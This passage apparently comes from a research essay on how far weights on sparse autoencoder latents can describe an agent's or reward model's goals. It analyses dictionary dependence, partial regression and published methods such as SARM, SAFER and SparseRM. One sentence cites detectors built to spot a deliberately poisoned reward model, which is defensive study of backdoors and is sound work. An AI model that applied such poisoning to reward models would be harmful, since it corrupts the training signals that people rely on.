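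Their theorem also allows for noise and for a dictionary that is too large. If the largest reconstruction error on any sample is small enough, the error in the recovered columns is at most proportional to it. If there are 100 true features, each of which appears in two of the sampled sets, a dictionary with 110 columns is guaranteed to contain at least 90 of them. However, these guarantees require a small error on every sample, and an autoencoder that explains 89% of the variance on average may reconstruct some inputs very badly.

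Two other papers relax or replace these conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) does not assume that the number of features is known and identifies the smallest possible set, but it still limits how many features each input contains. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an autoencoder can fully recover the true features when they are so rare that almost every input contains at most one. An autoencoder that uses 64 latents per token is far from that sparse.

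None of the sparse-coding theorems guarantees that training will find the unique solution, and results from different random seeds suggest that it often does not. One possible reason, given in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, is that the usual encoder, a single matrix followed by an activation function, may be too simple to find the sparse codes the theorems describe.

The same paper proves that even a perfectly stable decoder may not guarantee stable features, because some decoders allow several encoders with the same reconstruction accuracy. Suppose the decoder vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and at most two latents may be active. One encoder can reconstruct the vector (2, 1) as twice the first vector plus the second, and another as the first plus the third, so the two encoders give different feature matrices.

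To rule this out, the paper requires that decoding roughly preserve the length of the code vector for every combination of latents in the union of two observed codes. It reports that its learned dictionaries approximately satisfy this requirement, which makes the activations nearly unique for the given data. This is encouraging for the paper's modified autoencoders, whose latents can take either sign.

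### Sparse activations and sparse weights

Even if the dictionary were unique, the agent's goal might not be sparse in it. The uniqueness theorems concern sparse activations, where each input uses few latents and so each row of the feature matrix Φ has few nonzero entries. A sparse reward, by contrast, gives nonzero weight to few columns of Φ. An agent could put some weight on all 16,384 latents, and the reward of any one token would still be a sum of only 64 terms. Autoencoder training penalises or limits the activations and does not involve the reward weights.

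The two kinds of sparsity can conflict. In the example with three colours and three shapes, the dictionary with six latents uses two per object, one for the colour and one for the shape. The dictionary with nine latents uses one per object, so its activations are sparser. But a reward for blue things takes one nonzero weight in the first dictionary and three in the second.

With a sparsity prior, two dictionaries with the same span can give different fitted rewards. Suppose one investigator has the nine combination latents and another has all fifteen. Both dictionaries can express any reward on the nine kinds of object. The agent values blue circles and blue squares at 1 and six other kinds at 0, but nobody has observed how it treats blue triangles. Fitting the nine latents with an L1 penalty gives two nonzero weights and a reward of 0 for blue triangles. With all fifteen, the fit uses only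 the latent for blue, so blue triangles get a reward of 1. An L0 penalty gives the same results.

The second investigator is right if the agent generalises by colour, but the first may be right if its training rewarded two specific kinds of object. We can't determine this from the activations, because they show how the network represents objects but not which of them the agent values.

Continuous concepts are another reason to doubt that goals are sparse in latents. Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders divide such concepts among many overlapping latents. Suppose the latents for temperature are triangles centred every 5 degrees from −10 °C to 40 °C, and the agent's reward rises steadily with temperature, passing through zero at 0 °C. The fit then needs ten nonzero weights, while a dictionary with temperature itself as a feature would need only one. With the triangular latents, a strong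 L1 penalty would therefore penalise this simple goal as if it were complicated.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest treating whole geometric objects, rather than single directions, as the units of interpretation. A sparsity prior can do this by grouping the latents. The investigator computes each group's contribution to the reward on a list of inputs, takes the Euclidean length of that vector of contributions, and adds up the lengths over all groups. The sum is a penalty that favours rewards that use few groups, but it doesn't change if the features within a group are replaced by others with the same span. The investigator still has to decide which latents belong together, and might choose different groups for two different dictionaries.

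### Sparsity without a preferred basis

Shehab and colleagues use two simplicity priors that need no list of features. Both apply to an agent whose reward changes over time, with a reward function rₜ for each time step t.

The first prior favours rewards that change as rarely as possible. It is an L0 penalty on the differences between successive reward functions, and whether two functions differ doesn't depend on the basis. Minimising L0 is hard in general, but here a fast algorithm finds an exact solution by working backwards from the end and making each period of constant reward as long as possible. In tests with five changes, it found all five from 8 million observed trajectories, but only about one from 200,000.

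The second prior favours rewards that need few features, whatever those features are. Shehab and colleagues write rₜ = Uαₜ, where both the feature matrix U and the weights αₜ are unknown. They make the reward functions the columns of a matrix, whose rank is the smallest number of features that can produce all the rewards. A change of basis leaves this matrix unchanged, so the prior selects a span but not a basis for it. Minimising the rank is also hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is a substitute for rank much as L1 is for L0.

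Whether a low-rank prior determines the reward depends on what the investigator learns, as a version of the key-and-door example shows. Suppose the agent's reward is (1, 2, 3, 0) on Monday and (2, 1, 3, 0) on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the investigator learns only that the key alone and the door alone are each worth 2 more than neither, and sets the reward for neither to 0. The matrix of all three days' rewards has rank 2 only if both items together are worth 4, so the prior gives (2, 2, 4, 0) in every basis. But if the investigator learns only that both items together are worth 3 more than neither, every reward (v, 3 − v, 3, 0) keeps the rank at 2. The prior then restricts Wednesday's reward to the span of Monday's and Tuesday's, but doesn't determine v.

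In the 5 × 5 grid with the home and water cells, the agent had five actions and 50 time steps, so the matrix had 125 rows and 50 columns. The true reward had two features, one for each of these cells, which the method had to recover from the agent's policy.

Shehab and colleagues recovered a reward that came close to the optimum on the grid with blocked passages. They also tested a grid with "sticky" cells, in which every action had a 0.8 probability of leaving the agent in place. On this grid, the policy for the recovered reward scored −1.2438 on their likelihood measure, compared with −1.2223 for the true reward. A method that assumes gradually drifting weights scored −1.2778. Maximum entropy IRL, which had the true features but was restricted to a reward that stays constant over time, scored −1.3279.

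The rank prior is therefore uninformative about an agent whose reward never changes, because all the columns of the matrix are equal and its rank is at most 1, whatever the agent values. To study a model with a fixed goal, an investigator would need another source of columns, such as several agents whose rewards plausibly share a span.

The rank prior doesn't identify the individual features either, so Shehab and colleagues had to align their basis with the true features before comparing weights. Their plots of the home and water features are therefore evidence that the method found the right two-dimensional span. Before the alignment, one column of U could equally have been home plus water and the other home minus water. An investigator who doesn't already know the true features can't do this alignment, but can still use the recovered rewards to predict behaviour.

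## What the weight on a single latent can say

A positive weight in a fitted reward doesn't always mean that the agent likes the feature, nor does a negative weight always mean that it dislikes it. For the key-and-door agent, the weight on the same key feature is 1 in dictionary A and −1 in dictionary B. Investigators usually want to read a fitted reward one feature at a time, but here they would draw opposite conclusions about the key from the two dictionaries.

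### What a weight measures

Write ⟨f, g⟩ for the average of f times g over the inputs. Take one feature φᵢ from a dictionary without redundant features, predict it from all the others by least squares, and call the part that the prediction misses eᵢ. The average product of eᵢ with each of the other features is zero. If r = Σⱼ wⱼφⱼ, multiplying both sides by eᵢ and averaging therefore removes every term except wᵢ⟨φᵢ, eᵢ⟩, which equals wᵢ⟨eᵢ, eᵢ⟩. This gives

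wᵢ = ⟨r, eᵢ⟩ / ⟨eᵢ, eᵢ⟩.

The weight on feature i measures how the reward varies with eᵢ, the part of that feature that the other features don't explain. Statisticians call this weight a partial regression coefficient. The functions eᵢ/⟨eᵢ, eᵢ⟩ form the dual basis of the dictionary, and replacing a single feature can change every member of that basis and therefore every weight.

In A, the best prediction of the key feature from the door feature is half the door feature, which leaves a residual of (1, −0.5, 0.5, 0). The formula gives 1.5/1.5 = 1. In B, the other feature counts items, and the best prediction is half the count. The residual is (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), and the formula gives −0.5/0.5 = −1. B's residual compares the key-only outcome with the door-only outcome, so B's weight is the reward for the key alone minus the reward for the door alone. A's weight is the value of gaining a key while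 the door stays as it is, whereas B's is the value of gaining a key while giving up the open door, since the number of items must stay the same.

An investigator could instead ignore the second feature and compare the average reward with a key (2) to the average without one (1). The difference of 1 is the same in A and B because it involves no other feature. But this marginal association also reflects whatever tends to accompany the key. If an agent valued only open doors, and keys and open doors usually occurred together, the key would have a positive marginal association with reward but a weight of zero in A.

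The residual also determines how precisely a weight can be estimated. In ordinary regression, if the other latents explain 96% of a latent's variance, the standard error of its weight is five times as large as it would be if they explained none. In a redundant dictionary such as C, the residual is zero, so the formula for the standard error divides by zero.

The same latent can have different weights in two dictionaries, even if the dictionaries' latents fire on the same texts. Peng and colleagues give the example of a latent z₁ for jazz and a latent z₂ for John Coltrane that fires only when z₁ does. Suppose the reward is z₁ + 0.5z₂. Another dictionary with the same reconstruction has the latents z₁ + 2z₂ and z₂, which give the same reward with weights of 1 and −1.5. The Coltrane latent is identical in both dictionaries, so its activating texts would lead to the same description. But its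 weight is 0.5 in one and −1.5 in the other, so one investigator would report that the agent likes Coltrane and the other that it dislikes him.

### When a weight can be read alone

The weight on φᵢ equals ⟨r, φᵢ⟩/⟨φᵢ, φᵢ⟩ for every reward r only if φᵢ is orthogonal to every other feature, meaning that its product with each of them averages to zero over inputs. Latent activations are never negative, so the product of two latents averages to zero only if they never fire on the same input. When a latent fires alone on an input, its weight is the reward of that input divided by the latent's activation.

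The dictionary with nine latents for combinations of colour and shape meets this condition. Each weight is the reward for one kind of object. In the dictionary with six latents, every object activates one colour latent and one shape latent, so adding 1 to all the colour weights and subtracting 1 from all the shape weights leaves every object's reward the same. Even with the nine-latent dictionary, behaviour determines the weights only up to a shared constant, so an investigator can't tell whether blue squares have a positive value in themselves.

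Orthogonal decoder directions do not guarantee that each latent's weight can be identified. If two latents have orthogonal decoder vectors but always have equal activations, only the sum of their weights affects the reward, so no data could determine the individual weights.

The opposite case occurs in a real autoencoder. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two latents in a dictionary for the small language model Pythia-160M, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, so comparing decoder vectors would count them as nearly the same feature. But they fired 316 and 57 times, and only seven times together, so they are close to orthogonal as functions of the input.

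### The weights in SARM

Zhang and colleagues' reward model, SARM, is the main published case of reading and editing single latent weights. They trained the autoencoder on the last token of each sentence, so that its latents would capture the meaning of a passage more than of individual words. They then froze the encoder, discarded the language model's upper layers, and trained the lower layers together with a linear head on 80,000 pairs of responses. Even with the encoder frozen, a latent's response to a given text can change, because the layers below the encoder are still being trained.

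The dictionary has 16 latents for each coordinate of the hidden vector, or 65,536 for Llama 3 8B. SARM keeps the 192 largest at the final token of each response. More than 18,000 pairs of latents therefore fire together on each response, so the latents are far from orthogonal as functions of the input.

Zhang and colleagues explain why changing one weight gives precise control by citing the "approximately orthogonal nature of SAE features", but they don't report measuring orthogonality. If they mean that the decoder directions are nearly orthogonal, that doesn't affect the score, because SARM computes it from the latent activations without using the decoder.

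The paper's examples include two latents that fire together. GPT-4o described latent 58353 as concerning calculations and programming, and latent 5500 as general advice, but the same sentence about reusable code appears among the activating texts of both. Their weights are 8.01 × 10⁻⁴ and 7.63 × 10⁻⁴, and the two latents affect that sentence's score only through their total contribution. A dictionary that divided the material between them differently could give the sentence the same score with quite different weights.

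The published weights have plausible signs. All four latents described as being about guidance, ethics or mathematical and technical work have positive weights, as does the one for general advice. The five described as being about offensive, harmful or illegal content have negative weights. This is some evidence that reversals like the one in B are not typical, though the researchers chose these latents as showcase examples.

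Short training may also partly explain the signs. SARM was trained for three epochs in batches of 512, or about 470 steps, at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶. With an optimiser such as Adam, which moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, a weight could move by at most about 0.0019 in total. The published weights are between 0.00035 and 0.00089 in size, so they may not have converged.

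Early in training, a weight mostly reflects its latent's marginal association with the preferences. In dictionary B, the first gradient step from zero gives the key a weight of +0.23, but the weight converges to −1. The sign of a weight in a partly trained model can therefore match the latent's own correlation with the preferences only because the fit has not yet adjusted for the other latents.

#### Changes of dictionary

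Zhang and colleagues tested several other dictionaries on a smaller model. The overall score on RewardBench 2 stayed between 62.5 and 63.9 with 8 to 32 latents per hidden coordinate, and between 62.0 and 62.9 with K between 48 and 240. Changing the layer had a much larger effect, with a score of 36.2 at layer 7 and 62.5 at layer 14.

The stable scores suggest that dictionaries of different sizes can support about equally good reward functions, although two reward models with the same accuracy can still disagree on many pairs. Because a wide range of dictionaries does about equally well, a good score is weak evidence for the weights in any one of them. The researchers don't compare weights across these dictionaries and report no run with another random seed. A direct test would train SARM from two seeds on the same preference data and compare both the scores and the weights on matched latents.

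### What happens when someone edits a weight

To test whether they could control the model's preferences, Zhang and colleagues picked the latent most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of preferred responses to safety-related questions rose clearly. Scores for all other responses, including the rejected answers to the same questions, hardly changed.

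Part of this result holds in any dictionary. Changing wᵢ by Δ changes each response's score by Δzᵢ, which is zero where the latent is inactive. This follows from the linear head and does not require orthogonality or a correct description of the latent. It does not extend to the behaviour of a policy later trained on that score, because training would push the policy towards responses on which the latent is active.

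The key-and-door example shows how the size of the edit depends on the dictionary. Each row below applies the same instruction to the key's weight in both dictionaries.

| Change to the key's weight | New reward in A | New reward in B |
|---|---|---|
| add 1 | (2, 2, 4, 0) | (2, 2, 4, 0) |
| double it | (2, 2, 4, 0) | (0, 2, 2, 0) |
| set it to zero | (0, 2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 4, 0) |

Adding a fixed amount to a feature's weight has the same effect in every dictionary that contains the feature. Doubling the weight makes the key more valuable in A and worthless in B, and deleting the feature does the reverse. The effect of multiplying a weight, as in the SARM experiment, therefore depends on the rest of the dictionary. So does the effect of removing the contributions of chosen latents before retraining, as Beigi and colleagues do.

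The edit also doesn't show that SARM rewards safety. Preferred answers to dangerous questions are often refusals, so a latent for the usual wording of refusals could have produced the same shift. To show that SARM rewards safety, an investigator would need evidence that the latent fires on safe responses in general, and that the other latents firing on those responses neither supply most of the reward nor cancel it.

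### Scoring latents one at a time

*SAFER* avoids fitted weights. The researchers trained a reward model on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs and an autoencoder on its activations. They then gave each latent the score

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C),

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the latent's total activations on the chosen and rejected responses, and C is a constant that prevents rare latents from getting extreme scores. Apart from C, the score involves no other latent, so it is a marginal measure. It also uses the labels in the data and not the reward model's output. A high score therefore means that a latent distinguishes the responses people chose, whether or not the model's reward depends on it.

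The top latent, number 1472, shows how hard such a score can be to interpret. Its score of 0.59 means it is more active on chosen responses, yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful material. Perhaps the chosen responses name the harm to reject it, but we can't tell from the score and the description alone.

The latents were useful as a group. The researchers kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety, added up the activations of those with positive scores, and subtracted the activations of the rest. They ranked the training pairs by the difference in this total between the chosen and rejected responses. Reversing the labels of the top 5% of pairs lowered a small reward model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 71.8% but did not lower its accuracy on ordinary chat. Reversing a random 5% left safety accuracy at 92.8%.

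They also repeated the experiment with the autoencoder from before its fine-tuning on safety data, a modest change of dictionary. With 5% of the labels reversed, the result was similar, with a safety accuracy of 73.8%. But with only 0.5% reversed, the two dictionaries gave 83.1% and 91.1%. The group totals identified much the same kind of data but ranked the most important pairs differently.

#### Complete answers and good reasoning

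A latent can have a high marginal score because of something that merely accompanies its subject. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions that a language model had produced during reinforcement learning. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the activations for these solutions, then selected the latents that best separated the two groups.

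The separation was 0.79 on the selected latents and 0.005 on all the latents, on a scale from 0, where the groups overlap, to 1, where they are completely apart. But 99% of the high-reward solutions contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the others. A classifier given only a solution's length, whether its reasoning section was closed and whether it had a boxed answer ranked a high-reward solution above a low-reward one about 70% of the time. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the latents mostly distinguish complete solutions from incomplete ones. None of the latents from an autoencoder trained on ordinary text passed their selection test. Their results come from single runs, so the figures are rough.

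An investigator can use partial regression to check for a confound by choosing which features to hold fixed. Suppose a reward is 1 for complete solutions and 0 for incomplete ones. If 90% of careful solutions are complete but only 10% of careless ones are, careful solutions have an average reward 0.8 higher. Adding completeness as a feature reduces the weight on careful reasoning to zero. An investigator can add length and formatting to any dictionary in the same way and see which latents keep their weights. It is therefore useful that a latent's weight depends on the other features, as long as the investigator chooses the controls deliberately and reports them.

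SARM's latents may need checking because SARM reads them at the end of a response, so some of its positive weights could be rewards for finishing properly. The texts that activate latent 58353, the one for calculations and programming, include a boxed answer after the word "therefore", the kind of ending that marked high-reward solutions in the reasoning data. The latent for ethical considerations also fires on a polite closing offer of further help.

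### How much a description adds

A description written from the texts that activate a latent covers the cases where the latent fires, but can miss cases where it should fire and doesn't. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those that activated each latent, and counted how often the latent fired on them. They studied an autoencoder with a million latents for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents whose descriptions predicted their activations very well, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

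Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from real texts that activate it, so bad imitations don't explain the failures. Wider dictionaries also did worse on average. If a latent for ethical considerations misses half of the texts on ethics, its weight has no effect on the texts it misses, and other latents determine their reward.

The latents that contribute most to the activations can strongly affect a score, but they are also somewhat harder to describe. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 autoencoders by asking a language model to rank three texts by a latent's activation, using only the latent's description. For the quarter of latents with the largest share of total activation, the model ranked the texts perfectly 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. Among TopK autoencoders, the type SARM uses, the gap was about five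 percentage points.

Latents that barely learned anything can also have good descriptions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose decoder vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, and compared them with ordinary autoencoders on standard tests.

| Test | Decoder kept near random start | Fully trained |
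|---|---|---|
| how well descriptions predict activations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| recognising a concept from few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The constraint is looser than it may sound, because a vector of length 1 at this limit can have a learned component of length 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder vectors completely, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and reconstruction became much worse. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on autoencoders.

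Their results favour SARM in one respect. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them when all were equally common, while three other types recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. SARM's comparison with a randomly initialised layer measured the accuracy of the scores. Asking GPT-4o to describe the random layer's units too would show how much the descriptions depend on what the autoencoder learned.

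Learned latents can still be better features than raw activations. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes detectors trained on activations from a deliberately poisoned reward model. A small neural network that used autoencoder latents scored between 92.7 and 99.9 on six measures, while detectors using raw activations or principal components scored between 32.7 and 88.8. This is a good reason to build a reward from latents, but not to trust single weights, which would still change with the dictionary.

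### Goals as functions and goals as representations

Some readers will object that a goal is more than a reward function. Suppose one agent's network counts the items it has and adds 1 if the door is open, while another's tracks the key and the door separately and values them at 1 and 2. Both agents have the reward (1, 2, 3, 0) and make the same choices, but the first cares about having more things and the second cares about the key and the door in particular. On this view, a description of the goal that omits this difference is incomplete, and each agent has one correct dictionary.

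The difference can matter. If a lamp appears, the first agent may value it at 1 and the second at 0. Further training might also change the two agents differently, since an update to the item count would affect both keys and doors.

The lamp, however, reveals a difference between the reward functions themselves. They agree on four outcomes and disagree on a fifth, and an investigator who includes lamps among the inputs can detect this from behaviour. But a fit to behaviour cannot distinguish two agents that have the same reward on every input that could ever arise and compute it differently, because their choice probabilities are identical everywhere.

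Evidence about representation has to come from interventions on the agent's network. If an investigator held the item count at zero inside the first agent, its reward would become (0, 1, 1, 0). The same intervention would not affect the second agent, even if its network contained an item count that its choices never used. The objection is therefore correct that a goal can have a structure beyond its function, but a weight fitted to behaviour does not measure that structure.

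SARM is a special case because its final step is a weighted sum of latents. Its weights therefore describe how that reward model computes a score, but not how the human raters arrived at their preferences or the goals of a model trained on SARM's scores.

Interventions need controls too. The random baselines did as well as trained autoencoders at changing one fact without changing others, so success at such an edit doesn't show that a latent is a unit the network uses. Zhang and Wang used a stricter comparison for their latents for "the" and for possessives. They added each latent's decoder direction to the network's activations at places where neither latent was active, and measured the effect on the probability of a chosen next word. Both additions raised that probability by a similar amount, and by more than matched control directions did. The two latents activated on separate texts but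 had nearly the same effect on later computation, so a reward function fitted to them would have two weights, possibly with opposite signs, for what is largely one direction in its effect on the later layers.

### Readings that do not need a particular dictionary

#### Reward differences

The most direct replacement for a weight is the difference in reward between two outcomes. For the key-and-door agent, a key adds r(key) − r(neither) = 1 to the reward when the door is closed and r(both) − r(door) = 1 when it is open. These differences are the same in A, B and C.

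Reporting both differences also shows interactions that a single weight cannot. For the earlier agent that has no use for both items together, with reward (1, 2, 0, 0), a key is worth 1 when the door is closed and −2 when it is open. The additive fit reduced these two values to a single weight of −0.81 in A.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to measure whether reward models favour formatting. They had a language model write 500 pairs of responses with the same content, one formatted with headings, lists or similar markup and the other in plain text. The difference in reward within a pair is the effect of the formatting. They used the pairs to find ten latents that respond to formatting, then set those latents to zero. This raised accuracy on the hardest part of a benchmark by 7.3 points on average across six models. Computing the difference in reward requires no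 latents, so two investigators with different dictionaries could compute it for their fitted rewards and compare the results.

Such pairs need careful matching, or the difference in reward will also reflect other changes to the text. For agents that act over time, potential shaping can change the difference between two individual situations, so investigators should compare the total discounted rewards of two policies or trajectories that start from the same state. Preferably, these should never end, so that no potential is left over from a final state.

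#### The reward direction

If the reward is a linear function of the activation vector h, so that r = v·h + constant, the vector v summarises it without reference to any dictionary. A conventional reward model has such a vector in its final layer. The data determine v except along directions in which the activations never vary.

This reading avoids a practical problem with latents. Sun and colleagues used autoencoders trained on a base language model to analyse reward models fine-tuned from it. The autoencoders reconstructed the reward models' activations well only in layers 0 to 9, and the errors rose sharply after that. An investigator who divided v among such latents in a late layer would lose much of the reward to reconstruction error, which does not affect v itself.

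To see how v relates to a concept, the investigator can average the change in h across matched pairs of texts and take the dot product of v with this average. The result equals the average reward difference for the pairs. It stays the same when the activations are written in other coordinates, provided v changes to match. The angle between v and the concept's direction can change, because stretching some coordinates changes angles. Two networks with the same outputs can therefore give different angles for the same reward.

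A reward built from latents is nonlinear in h but has a gradient at almost every point. In SARM, the gradient is the weighted sum of the encoder directions of the 192 active latents, so it differs between responses. Two dictionaries that give the same reward for all activations near a response also give the same gradient there, even when their weights on individual latents differ.

#### Contributions of groups and subspaces

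An investigator can also divide the features into two groups and add up each group's contribution to the reward. Changing the basis within each group leaves both totals unchanged, provided the two groups' spans share only the zero function, but mixing features across the groups changes the totals. For example, the key feature contributes (1, 0, 1, 0) in A and (−1, 0, −1, 0) in B because the second group has a different span in each dictionary. Investigators comparing group contributions must therefore agree on both spans.

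Two dictionaries can agree on less and still give the same share of the reward's variance explained by one group alone, because that share depends only on the group's span and the inputs. With a constant term and the four outcomes weighted equally, the key feature alone explains 20% of the variance in (1, 2, 3, 0) in both A and B. The loss from removing the key feature also depends on the span of the features that remain. It is 20% in A but only 10% in B, where the item count partly replaces the key feature. Neither quantity depends on the basis within a group.

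If the unstable latents of two autoencoders lie in the same region of activation space, that region can serve as the group. If the reward is linear in h, investigators can project h onto the region and compute v times the projection. They will get the same contribution for both autoencoders even if none of the unstable latents match. If the reward is not linear in h, they have to compare the latent spans of the two groups instead.

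*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that already works with a subspace. It selects 256 latents that fire at different rates on preferred and rejected responses, takes the dot product of the activation vector h with each latent's decoder direction, and passes the 256 results to a small neural network. No latent has a single weight in this model, because its effect on the score can depend on the other 255 values. The network's first layer can compensate for any invertible change of the 256 directions, so another dictionary whose selected directions span the same subspace can produce exactly the same rewards. An investigator could measure the subspace's contribution to a particular score by replacing the part of h in the subspace with its average value and recording the change in score.
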